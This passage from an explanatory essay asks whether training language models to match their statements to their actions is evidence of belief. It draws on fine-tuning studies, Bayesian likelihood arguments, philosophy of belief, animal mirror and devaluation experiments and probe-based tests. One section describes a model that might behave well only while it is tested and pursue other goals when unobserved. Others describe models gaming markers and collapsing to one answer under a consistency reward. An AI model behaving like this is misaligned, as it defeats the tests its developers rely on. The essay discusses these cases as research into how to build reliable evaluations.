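| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.9 | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
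| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 26.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.4 | 23.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.4 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 17.8 | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.1 | 27.8 | 22.2 |

The spread appeared in every model and at every level, but it was partial, since the trained models chose the trained belief on only 31 to 41 per cent of items. Answers to the coping questions, which ask what the person does, changed least on average, about half as much as the self-descriptions.

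### Similar wording or a shared belief?

Wu and colleagues checked whether the test replies were worded like the training text. None of the replies appeared in it, and only 1.7 per cent shared a run of five words with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third of items with matching replies most like the training text shifted by 39 points, while the third with replies least like it still shifted by 15. Removing the most similar items changed the overall results by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked.

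A general change of tone doesn't fully explain the results either. When a trained model chose a reply that matched the tone of its training, negative or positive, that reply expressed the trained belief 46 to 52 per cent of the time. If only tone mattered, the figure would be 33 per cent. "Unlovable" was an exception, since training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

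*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether training a model's choices also changes its statements. Models trained on depressive choices were more likely than models trained on healthy choices to pick depressive answers on a standard questionnaire that was not in the training data. But their output also differed on neutral and ambiguous prompts, so a gloomier tone overall could explain the result.

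Wu and colleagues' best evidence for a common source comes from the models' activations. The researchers measured how training had changed the activations on the trained kind of question, then added that change to an untrained model's activations. This moved the model's choices on the other kinds of question towards the same belief, by up to 30 to 60 per cent of the shift that training produced.

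Another check, however, showed that much of the spread was a general preference for certain kinds of sentence. A trained model might favour certain replies whatever the situation, so the researchers subtracted the score that each reply got after the prompt "Say something." This cut Llama-3.1-8B's shift to 6.1 points, and the model now barely favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. A person who believes she is incapable would also say such things often, but her belief should affect her replies more when she faces an exam than when someone asks her to say something.

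It is also unclear whether the belief was about the models themselves. Within each training format, the models' judgements about themselves changed about as much as their judgements about other people, including a character who never appeared in training. The models may have learned how a certain kind of person thinks and applied it to everyone.

### Whether the spread reaches action

Most of the untrained material in these studies is more text. A Reddit verdict judges someone else's conduct, and a coping reply only describes what a person does. Even Xu and colleagues' questions about deeds have no consequences for the model.

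Wu and colleagues' behavioural tasks come closer. They added the option "I don't know" to 817 factual questions and looked at those that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model had answered correctly without it. The "incapable" versions gave the new option an average probability of 10 to 20 per cent, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the "capable" ones. Imitation is an unlikely explanation, because the phrase appeared in only four of the 343 training replies for "incapable". Selecting an option is an action only in a weak sense, but the result is useful because it shows that the training changed whether a model would give an answer that it could get right.

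In every set of models tested, "worthless" versions were also less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, as the researchers had predicted. The results were weaker in games about dividing money, which most resemble actions with consequences. "Worthless" versions claimed only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points less than "worthy" ones in a negotiation. They also accepted unfavourable divisions less often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers scored all these tasks from the probabilities of prepared responses, so the models never had to carry out a choice or deal with its consequences.

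Nie and colleagues also tested some of their models in a text-based game where each choice affects what happens next. Lowering the value a model placed on achievement had the clearest effect, while lowering the value it placed on power had mixed effects. The game rewards achievement, so the first result is a fairly close match between the trained statement and the action.

### Why the results differ

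The studies that found spread trained one attitude at a time, with hundreds or thousands of examples that all pointed the same way. Xu and colleagues reversed many unrelated answers, which did less to encourage general learning. This is probably the most important difference, but nobody has tested it cleanly. Wu and colleagues found that spread was less specific when they mixed in replies expressing other beliefs than with neutral replies. But their measure subtracts any shift towards those other beliefs, so training on those replies would lower the score even if the target belief spread just as well.

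The studies also differ in how small a change they could detect. Nie and colleagues measured shifts in probability, which can be large even when no verdict changes, while Xu and colleagues counted changed answers. In the behavioural tasks, Wu and colleagues compared models trained on opposite beliefs, which can produce a bigger difference than comparing either with the original model.

The results also depend on how closely the attitude is linked to the behaviour being tested. It makes sense for a model that presents itself as incapable to answer "I don't know", but an agreeable person can keep a moral opinion when someone disagrees. Even in people, broad personality traits only weakly predict particular actions. This may explain why persona prompts barely changed behaviour in Han and colleagues' study, while prompts describing one of the six beliefs reproduced Wu and colleagues' behavioural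 effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

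## Whether trained agreement counts as evidence of belief

Wu and colleagues changed some of their models' choices by training only brief verbal reactions, so training can sometimes alter whatever guides both the reactions and the choices. A developer could also reward a model directly for matching its actions to its statements, until the two match almost every time. Whether this training would make the model more of a believer is a separate question from whether the match would be evidence that the model has beliefs.

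Training could give a model a belief while making the agreement between its statements and actions useless as evidence of one. A pupil who gets the exam questions in advance may learn the subject by working through them, but her high mark is no longer evidence that she has, because she could have earned it by memorising the answers. Agreement can also be evidence of a belief that training did not produce, as when a model already acts on its own estimates and a developer then trains it to write shorter answers. If training on some tasks leads a model to act on its statements in very different ones, the training has produced belief and the agreement is evidence of it. Neither is true if the model has only memorised matching pairs of statements and actions.

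### How much a match is worth

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the support. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | shared state) / P(match | no shared state)

A shared state here means a single state that guides both what the model says and does. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The last two columns show how someone who starts at 50 per cent should revise that estimate.

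| | Match if shared state | Match if none | Ratio | Shared state, given a match | Shared state, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% | 13% |
| After direct training on matches | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% | 29% |
| After training on task reward alone | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 68% | 8% |

Before training, a model with no shared state might still match 30 per cent of the time through luck or similar wording. Direct training strengthens whatever produces a match, including memorised pairs and stock phrases, so the same model now matches 95 per cent of the time. A match is then almost as likely without a shared state as with one, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. A mismatch is more informative because it lowers the probability of a shared state from 50 to 29 per cent.

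Collecting more matches doesn't help much. It would take about 35 independent matches after direct training to provide as much evidence as one match before it. In practice the matches wouldn't be independent, because memorisation of the training pairs could explain all of them.

The argument depends mainly on the 0.95 figure, and so on the assumption that training can produce matches about as well without a shared state as with one. This is plausible when the model has an easy way to match without a shared state, such as repeating its final answer at the end of its rationale, but less so when a medical model has to match its decisions to its stated risks for thousands of unfamiliar patients. If a model without a shared state could do that only half the time, the ratio would be about 2, even though the developer had trained directly for matches.

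The calculation also shows how the two questions are connected. If a developer has good reason to think that her training method gives 80 per cent of models a shared state, she should start at 80 per cent instead of 50, and a match then raises this to 80.5. She can be fairly confident that the model has a shared state, but her confidence comes from what she knows about the method.

An outsider may not know how the developer trained the model. If direct training and no relevant training seem equally likely, the outsider should average the figures in the first two rows. The averages are 0.94 with a shared state and 0.625 without one, a ratio of 1.5, so the possibility of direct training is enough to remove half of the original evidence.

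### If nobody rewarded the match

Schmied and colleagues rewarded only the buttons' payouts, so a model with no shared state had no direct incentive to match its presses to its rationales. The table therefore lists a lower figure for such a model after training on task reward (0.45), and a match remains fairly good evidence.

But task reward can also make statements and actions match by making both accurate. Suppose a model chooses between two options, its statements are right with probability s, its actions are right with probability a, and the errors are unrelated. The two then match with probability

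sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

If a model's statements and actions are each right 60 per cent of the time, with no connection between them, they match in 52 per cent of cases; if each is right 95 per cent of the time, they match in 90.5 per cent. Two good thermometers show the same temperature without being connected. So for a model that has become very accurate, 0.45 is too low, and a match is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

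The model's mistakes are then better evidence than its successes. If its statements are 95 per cent accurate and their errors are unrelated to the errors in its actions, at most about one wrong action in 20 would come with a matching wrong statement. If most wrong actions did, the statements and actions would probably have a common source. That source might still be outside the model, since a popular misconception in the training text could have caused each mistake separately.

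### If belief is a broad pattern

Whether training can make a model believe something depends partly on what belief is. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel argues that believing something consists entirely in being disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. For example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. On this view, anyone who robustly has this pattern across a wide variety of situations has the belief, whatever their brain is like and however they acquired the pattern.

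Schwitzgebel groups Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson together as interpretationists. In their views, whether something has a belief depends on whether its behaviour and surroundings make it proper to interpret it as having one. The details of its internal workings matter only in how they affect its behaviour.

His main argument is that people care what others believe because they want to know what those others would do, feel and infer. Suppose some of your friends turned out to have very unusual brains, and scientists reserved the word "belief" for everyone else. You would need a new word for what all your friends have in common, and that word would be more useful than "belief".

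On this kind of view, training can make a model more of a believer just by extending the pattern, and it doesn't matter that a reward produced the change. Training can also settle a mixed case. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) considers someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as though they were not, and describes that person as in between believing it and not. A model that reports a wall and then walks into it is in a similar position. Training it to avoid the wall brings it closer to believing that the wall is there, while training it only to stop reporting the wall brings it closer to the false belief that there is no wall.

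Agreement in only one question format isn't enough to show belief, though, just as we would hardly say a person believes something if they agree with it only on multiple-choice forms. After consistency fine-tuning, Alpaca-30B nearly always agreed with its own answer when choosing between two, but it did little better than chance when judging whether a single answer was true or false.

Schwitzgebel's own version also requires the right conscious experiences, so a model with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer. He suggests the term "belief*" for what a system has when it meets only the behavioural part of the standard. The minimal notion of belief, a state that responds to evidence and guides both statements and actions, doesn't require experience either. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls for more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing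 knowledge, beliefs and desires.

Trained agreement is not good evidence of belief even if belief is defined as a pattern. The pattern covers an unlimited number of situations, and a test can sample only a few. If the developer has trained the model on situations like those in the test, the sample is unrepresentative. The likelihood calculation works as before, with "broad pattern" in place of "shared state". A model with a broad pattern might match on 98 per cent of the trained questions, and a model whose pattern ends where its training ended might match on 95 per cent, so a match would do little to distinguish them.

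### Teaching people to keep their word

People also learn through reward and punishment to match their actions to their words. Parents praise children for doing what they said they would do, and adults can lose friends and jobs for failing to. We don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

The goal of a process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to critics who say that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and it has produced humans, who can track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model that has learned to match its statements and actions may do so by forming beliefs.

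The comparison with children is a good reply to the claim that training rules out belief, but it doesn't show that training produces belief. A toddler looks for a toy where she last saw it long before anyone rewards her for being consistent. When her parents later teach her to keep her word, she already has beliefs to express. Whether a model has anything similar before training is part of the dispute. A child also gets only occasional praise and has to work out how it applies to new situations, while a model may train on thousands of examples in the same format as the test.

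Agreement between what people say and do is also weaker evidence of belief when they have an incentive to make the two agree, as when a walker is paid whenever her route matches her remarks about the ice.

### Does consistency favour one shared state?

Pres and colleagues suggest why strong pressure to be consistent might produce a shared state. A model that has to describe its behaviour correctly in many contexts could store a separate link between each behaviour and its description, or it could produce both from one representation of what it is, what it tends to do and how others treat it. They argue that the single representation is more compact, and that the case for it gets stronger as the consistency requirements become stronger and more general, though they add that such a representation is "not strictly required".

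The same reasoning can apply to beliefs about the world. Suppose a medical model must produce 50 consistent answers and decisions about each of 1,000 patients. Storing every output separately would take 50,000 entries. Storing one risk estimate for each patient and 50 rules for turning an estimate into an output would take 1,050. For a single patient, though, separate storage would take 50 entries, and the estimate and rules would take 51. The argument is therefore strong when a model must be consistent across many different cases, but has no force when training repeats a few fixed questions.

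The most compact way for a model to be consistent may be useless. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, it eventually gave the same answer to every problem, which requires storing only one answer. Efficiency favours a shared state only if something else, such as a reward for correct answers, rules out simpler ways of being consistent.

Even a real shared state might not be the belief that the model's words express. It could represent what a good assistant ought to appear to think, and guide both what the model says and what it does while it is observed. Pres and colleagues raise this as an objection to consistency training, because a model with a stable representation of itself might recognise when developers are testing it and pursue other goals when they aren't. They answer that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency requirements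 cover more situations. That seems right, provided the situations include some in which the model would otherwise have behaved differently.

The available evidence is too limited to settle whether trained agreement counts as evidence of belief. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt, its internal activations for the two versions moved further apart, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. Wu and colleagues found a change in activations that carried over from one kind of statement to others, which fits the argument better. But neither experiment used the broad consistency training that Pres and colleagues have in mind.

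### If belief is an internal state with a job

Other philosophers reject the idea that belief is only a pattern. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's view with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, two models could behave identically in every test so far even though only one has the belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein take a practical version of this approach. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a sentence as true, false or probable and then use that mark in producing its output. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

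| Requirement | What it asks of the representation | What training on agreement might do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | Raise or lower it |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and doesn't change when the wording does | Make outputs more coherent, perhaps without changing the representation |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Little, if training covers few subjects |
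| Use | The model relies on it to produce outputs, as a believer would | Strengthen the link to outputs, or bypass it |

Agreement between a model's statements and its actions is a kind of coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify belief. A representation that marks sentences by what most Westerners believe, or by what is both true and easy to check, can be about as logically consistent as one that marks them by what is true. A model could therefore act in line with its statements because both follow popular opinion. To distinguish this from tracking the truth, researchers would need to test the model on cases where popular opinion is wrong.

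Accuracy can mislead for a similar reason. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to detect when the model was processing a true sentence. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that went along with truth only in the original sentences. A high agreement score after training can likewise reflect something that goes along with belief only in the cases tested.

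To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation. Agreement between the model's statement and its recommendation could not show this alone, because the model could have memorised both.

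Training on agreement may still create beliefs. It might lead a model to rely on a representation it had previously ignored, which would bring it closer to meeting the use requirement. The objection is that training could produce the same agreement score by creating a shortcut instead.

Supporters of superficialism can reply that the requirements are too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief need no internal representation. They looked inside models partly because behavioural evidence was limited in 2024, when they described models as having no long-term plans and no robust way of affecting the world. Agents that operate phones and write software now provide much more behaviour to study. Internal evidence also has problems. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research in which a model seemed to represent truth differently for positive and negative statements about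 cities, which counts against uniformity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour.

*Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016) describes a person who lacks the usual internal architecture but acts and feels just like a believer, both in her actual circumstances and in a wide range of hypothetical ones. It seems better to say that she has the belief than to deny it because of her architecture. This is a strong case against making any particular architecture a condition of belief. However, the example stipulates what she would do in the hypothetical situations, and nobody knows this about a model trained on agreement. Internal evidence is therefore valuable even to a superficialist, because it can help predict what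 the model will do in untested situations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

### Systems that reproduce the signs of a mind

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar difficulty in research on sentience, the capacity to feel. In an essay in YFile (2023), York University's news site, they explain that scientists judge whether an animal feels pain by looking for markers, such as nursing a wound or coming to prefer a place where it received a painkiller. Such behaviour makes it more likely that the animal feels pain, because pain leads humans to do the same things.

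Andrews and Birch see what they call the gaming problem in language models. A model learns from a huge amount of human writing, including many convincing descriptions of feelings, so it can reproduce the markers of sentience without being sentient or intending to deceive. They compare it to a robotic patient that researchers at Imperial College London built to train doctors. The robot registers pressure and displays a pained expression modelled on a typical human response, so its expression is not evidence that it feels pain.

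Animals don't raise this problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that nobody who studies a mouse needs to worry about whether it knows what humans find persuasive. With AI, he writes in *The Edge of Sentience*, "two explanations compete" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Edge of Sentience Summarizes Research on Animals', AIs' Feelings*, 2025).

Andrews and Birch are writing about feelings, but their argument also applies to belief. Agreement between what someone says and does is a marker of belief, and a model can learn to show it from text in which people mostly act on what they say. A model can also acquire the marker through direct training, which makes it more like the robotic patient, because the developer has then built it to display the marker.

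How much evidential value a marker loses to gaming depends on how well the gaming works, so Andrews and Birch go too far when they write that a marker loses its value once it is susceptible to gaming. Suppose that imitation raises the chance of a match from 0.3 to 0.6 in a model with no shared state, while the chance with a shared state stays at 0.9. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, so a match is weaker evidence but still evidence. It becomes worthless as evidence only when gaming produces matches about as reliably as a shared state does, as in the example of direct training.

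Belief is also harder to fake than pain. A robot could grimace, protect an injured arm and seek out painkillers, and it would still make sense to ask whether it felt anything. A nursing robot might say the pills are in the second drawer, fetch them from there, warn a visitor not to let a child open that drawer, and look elsewhere after seeing a nurse move them. To imitate a believer this well, it has to keep track of where the pills are and use that information in what it says and does, which is all that the minimal notion of belief requires. The gaming problem is therefore serious for narrow displays of belief and much less so for broad ones. A match on a trained task is a narrow display, so this argument doesn't restore its value as evidence.

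Andrews and Birch recommend looking for features of a system's architecture that it can't game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. They admit that we can't use current theories of consciousness to identify which features matter, because those theories are based on evidence from humans. Researchers who study belief are in a better position because they have a reasonably clear account of what a belief does, even if they disagree about whether having a belief requires anything more.

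### Training self-reports that someone can check

Training can also make a model's statements about itself better evidence, if it rewards accuracy. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) look for a way to tell whether AI systems have conscious experiences, desires and other morally important states. They don't trust what current models say about this, because the statements may copy human writing or reflect what human raters preferred. They propose training models on questions about themselves that developers can check, such as how accurately they answer questions on some topic, whether they wrote a particular output, or which text in a prompt influenced their answer most. Developers would then test the models on kinds of checkable question that were left out of training. Good results would give developers some reason to trust the models'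 answers to questions that nobody can check, such as whether they have desires.

The plan avoids the main problem with direct training because it never rewards the reports of interest. Perez and Long recommend discarding any example from training with human feedback in which the model says that it does or doesn't have desires. The likelihood ratio for those reports can then rise. Suppose that, before training, a model reports a preference 60 per cent of the time if it has the preference and 50 per cent if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.2. If training on checkable questions makes its self-reports more accurate in general, the figures might become 90 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

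A developer could test for belief in the same way, by rewarding a model for correctly predicting its own decisions in medical cases and then checking whether its statements match its actions when it books flights or repairs software. She would learn little from agreement in the medical cases, because she had trained for it, but agreement in the other tasks would be informative.

To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, Perez and Long also suggest training a second model on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of a question about its own accuracy. They would then compare how often each model reports a state. If the model trained on questions about itself reports a preference 60 per cent of the time and the second model 40 per cent, the odds of reporting it are 2.25 times as high for the first. Perez and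 Long would count this as introspective evidence for the preference. The difference shows that learning to answer questions about itself changed what the model says. But the figure is not a likelihood ratio, and it supports the existence of the preference only if the training also made such reports more accurate.

The proposal depends on accuracy carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, and later experiments give it mixed support. Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reports about decisions that were not part of the training. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to report how often they say yes, their reports about most other behaviour hardly improved. Questions about desires are even further from the ones a developer can check. Perez and Long say they are not confident their method will work.

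Training might also create the state that the model reports. Suppose a developer rewards a companion chatbot for telling the truth, and its users reward it for saying that it likes long conversations. Only a chatbot that really likes them can earn both rewards, so together they favour having the preference as well as reporting it. If the chatbot reports the preference after training, the report is weak evidence that it had the preference before. If it denies the preference despite the pressure, the denial is evidence that the original model lacked it too.

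This argument supports the idea that training can make a model more of a believer, but it depends on the reward for truthfulness penalizing false claims about preferences, which nobody can check. A chatbot that falsely says it likes long conversations may receive as much reward as one that really likes them. The argument works better for beliefs that guide action, because claims about those can be partly checked. A model that says a path is open must also take the path when it leads to the goal, and plan other routes on the same assumption. Getting the reward without the belief becomes harder as the model is tested in more varied situations.

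Perez and Long propose several checks on self-reports, including consistency. If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", neither answer is good evidence of whether it feels pain. The model might still feel pain, just as a parrot that repeats both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" might. A developer could remove the contradiction by training the model to give the same answer to both questions. The model would then pass the check whether or not its self-reports had become more accurate, so the developer would need another way to test their accuracy.

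## Tests that stay informative after training

After training a model to agree with itself, a developer needs a test that the training did not prepare it to pass. Researchers who study animals have faced this problem for decades, because an animal can learn to perform the behaviour that they treat as a sign of a mental capacity.

### Trained animals at the mirror

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked chimpanzees' faces with dye while they were unconscious and later gave them a mirror. They touched the marks on their own faces, which Gallup took as evidence that they recognised themselves. Gallup and Anderson wrote in *The Cognitive Animal* that many studies had since confirmed self-recognition in chimpanzees and that it was also well established in orang-utans, but that most studies had found no convincing evidence of it in gorillas.

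Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner doubted that the mirror test revealed anything about animals' minds. Pigeons don't naturally use mirrors to explore their bodies, so in 1981 the three researchers taught them to. According to Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness*, the birds learned to peck at dots on their own bodies and at blue dots on a wall behind them that they had found with a mirror. The researchers then put a dot on each bird's chest and a bib round its neck, so that it could see the dot only in the mirror. After ten days of training, the birds pecked at the right place. Skinner and his colleagues concluded that this behavior was no reason to credit a pigeon with self-awareness.

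Uchino and Watanabe note in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014) that some researchers could not confirm the result, but that their own pigeons also passed after similar training.

Monkeys usually fail the mirror test too. In 2015, Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror by shining a skin-irritating laser on their faces and rewarding them for touching the spot. Most of them later touched harmless marks that they could see only in the mirror. They also began using the mirror to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see, which nobody had trained them to do. Gallup and James Anderson argued that this kind of training produces the response without producing self-recognition.

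The pigeons show that a pass is weak evidence in an animal that has been rewarded for touching marks. They don't show that Gallup was wrong about chimpanzees, because nobody had rewarded the chimpanzees for this. The monkeys' unprompted use of the mirror is better evidence than the fact that they touched the marks, since it goes beyond what earned them food.

A test can be uninformative even if the behaviour it measures was never rewarded. Epstein and colleagues had rewarded pigeons for pecking at their own bodies and for using a mirror, but not for doing both at once. When the pigeons did both, the behaviour was new, but the two trained habits were enough to explain it. A test for a language model has the same weakness if it only combines things the model learned separately.

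### When the reward loses its value

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because pressing has become an automatic response to the lever. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to distinguish the two. They trained rats to press the lever and then, away from the lever, paired the pellets with illness to make them unattractive. Then they let the rats press again but gave them no pellets. A rat that acts on a belief about what pressing brings should press less, and theirs did. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

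Withholding the pellets in the last stage prevents the rat from learning by trial and error that pressing now leads to something nasty. Shea (2008) describes an immediate and strong response to the loss of value as the signature of a goal-directed system. A habit can also change, but only after the animal has considerable experience of the new results.

Adams found in 1982 that rats often kept pressing the lever after much longer training. Such a rat would still refuse a pellet if offered one, so it has learned that pellets are bad, but its pressing doesn't depend on that knowledge. Similarly, Gemma2 27B could compute the right button and press another.

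Long practice does not always produce habits. Rats can stay sensitive to devaluation when they have two actions that bring clearly different foods, such as grain and sugar. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to create inflexible habits in people through extended training. So a developer can't infer from the number of training examples that a model's action has become a habit.

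In a companion experiment, the pellets keep their value, but the experimenters start delivering them whether or not the rat presses. Pressing then no longer makes pellets more likely, so a rat that tracks what its action causes will stop.

### Changing the fact or the goal

Both experiments have counterparts for language models. Suppose a model orders supplies for a clinic. North delivers on Friday and charges more, while South delivers on Monday and charges less. The clinic wants its supplies as soon as possible. In one conversation the model says which supplier is faster, and in another it places the order. A developer has trained it to order from whichever supplier it calls faster, and now changes the prompts:

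| Change | Correct statement: who is faster? | Correct order | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | North | North | |
| North's van breaks down until Tuesday | South | South | The model memorised its answers |
| The clinic now cares only about price | North | South | The order follows the statement by habit, or the statement is adjusted to fit the order |
| North has a new logo | North | North | Any change disturbs the model |

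The change of goal is the closest parallel to devaluation. It is also a hard test for a model that has learned only to match its statements to its orders, because the model should now say that North is faster but order from South, a combination that would have lowered its reward in training. If it orders from South and also starts to say that South is faster, its statements and orders still match, but it has changed what it says about speed to fit its order.

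The experimenter should ask for the order immediately after the change, as with the rats. If the model first places a few orders and reads complaints about the price, it can correct itself from those complaints without using what it knew about the suppliers. The experimenter should also check that the model has understood the change. Rat researchers can offer the pellet to see whether the animal refuses it. Here, the experimenter can ask the model what the clinic wants and when North's van will be running again.

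Changing a fact is an imperfect test of a shared state. If both prompts mention the broken van, the model can interpret each one correctly and choose the same supplier both times without a lasting state behind the two outputs. One remedy is to make the evidence hard to interpret, so that two separate readings would sometimes lead to different suppliers. Another is to train the new fact into the model's weights using only statements, then see whether its orders change. But Davidson and colleagues found that a newly trained fact may not replace the old one.

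### A held-out test with a control

To find out whether trained agreement extends to new situations, a developer needs a held-out test, which covers a kind of agreement that training did not reward. Suppose she has trained a model to choose treatments that match its statements about patients. She then tests it on 200 software items. In each item, the model says in one conversation which of two components is faulty, and in another it runs a command to replace one of them. Its statement and command agree on 75 per cent of the items.

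That number means little without a comparison, so she trains a second copy of the original model as a control. She uses the same statements and treatment choices but pairs them at random, so that a statement about one patient goes with the choice made for another. The vocabulary, format and amount of training are the same, but nothing in the control's training rewards a link between statement and choice. Suppose the control's statements and choices agree on 55 per cent of the software items.

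The difference is 20 percentage points. If the items are independent, its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.047

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 29. Chance in the choice of items is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

The interval does not account for several other explanations, including that the mismatched training may have damaged the control. If the original model's statements and actions already agreed 70 per cent of the time, then matched training added only 5 of the 20 points, with an interval from about −4 to 14, and the other 15 came from damage to the control. The developer should therefore test the original model as well.

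Greater accuracy could also explain the difference. If the trained model's statements and commands are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 74.5 per cent of the items. If the control's are each right 66 per cent of the time, they will agree on 55 per cent. These are almost exactly the scores in the example, so the developer has to report accuracy alongside agreement.

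Mistakes that match between statement and action would be better evidence. The trained model's statement would be wrong on about 30 items, and if its errors in statement and action were unrelated, it would replace the component it had wrongly blamed in only four or five of them. Thirty items is a small sample, so it would be sensible to include many difficult faults from the start.

The 200 items may also be less independent than they look. If they are ten versions each of 20 faults, and results for versions of the same fault have a correlation of 0.3, the items carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to 2–38 points. Randomness in training adds further uncertainty, because two copies trained on the same data can score differently. Training several copies of each kind would show how large this effect is.

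A held-out test can also become less informative with use. If the developer trains ten equally good models and keeps the one that scores best on the 200 items, its score will be about 5 points too high on average, because the models' scores differ only by chance. If she keeps adjusting her method until that score rises, the test has become part of the training, even though no reward ever depended on it. In either case, she needs new items for the final measurement.

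The kind of agreement the developer holds out matters more than the number of items. New questions in the old format are a weak test, because Alpaca-30B did well on them but little better than chance when the format changed. Moving from patients to software, and from multiple-choice answers to commands, leaves the model fewer shortcuts. She should still ask which trained habits the model could combine to pass, as with the pigeons. For example, a model that has learned to repeat the most recently named option might do well if the statement and the command list the components in the same order. Changing the order would expose this habit.

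Even a clear difference between the two models shows only that matched training taught something general. How strongly the difference supports a shared state depends on how often a model without one would do equally well. For self-descriptions, the developer would also need a generic-subject control.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests can't cover every situation, which is one reason to examine what a model represents internally. Okcu and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-20b in the maze, using probes on its activations to read its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They combined these readings with an estimate of how much the model valued each state to calculate how much value each move lost.

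Let b be the model's estimated belief, which gives a probability to each possible state s of the maze, and let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that move a would lead to from s. The average loss compared with always choosing the best move for the true state is the expected regret, Δ. It has two parts:

R = max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max over a′ of Q(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)]

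where E is the average over the states under belief b. R is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not choosing the best single move given the belief. I is the value of knowing the true state before choosing, which the model can't be blamed for missing. Together they make up the whole loss, so Δ = R + I.

Suppose the model could be in either of two corridors. Moving up is worth 4 in the left corridor and 0 in the right one, while moving right is worth 1 in the left and 3 in the right. The model moves right:

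| Probability of left corridor | Value of up | Value of right | Value if it knew | R | I | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At 90 per cent, moving right is a bad choice by the model's own estimate, while at 60 per cent, most of the loss comes from uncertainty about its location.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 moves, comparing the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to answer immediately:

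| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap shrank even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. On unfamiliar states, the position to which the probe assigned the highest probability was within one cell of the true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's moves became more consistent with its beliefs, but not because those beliefs became more precise.

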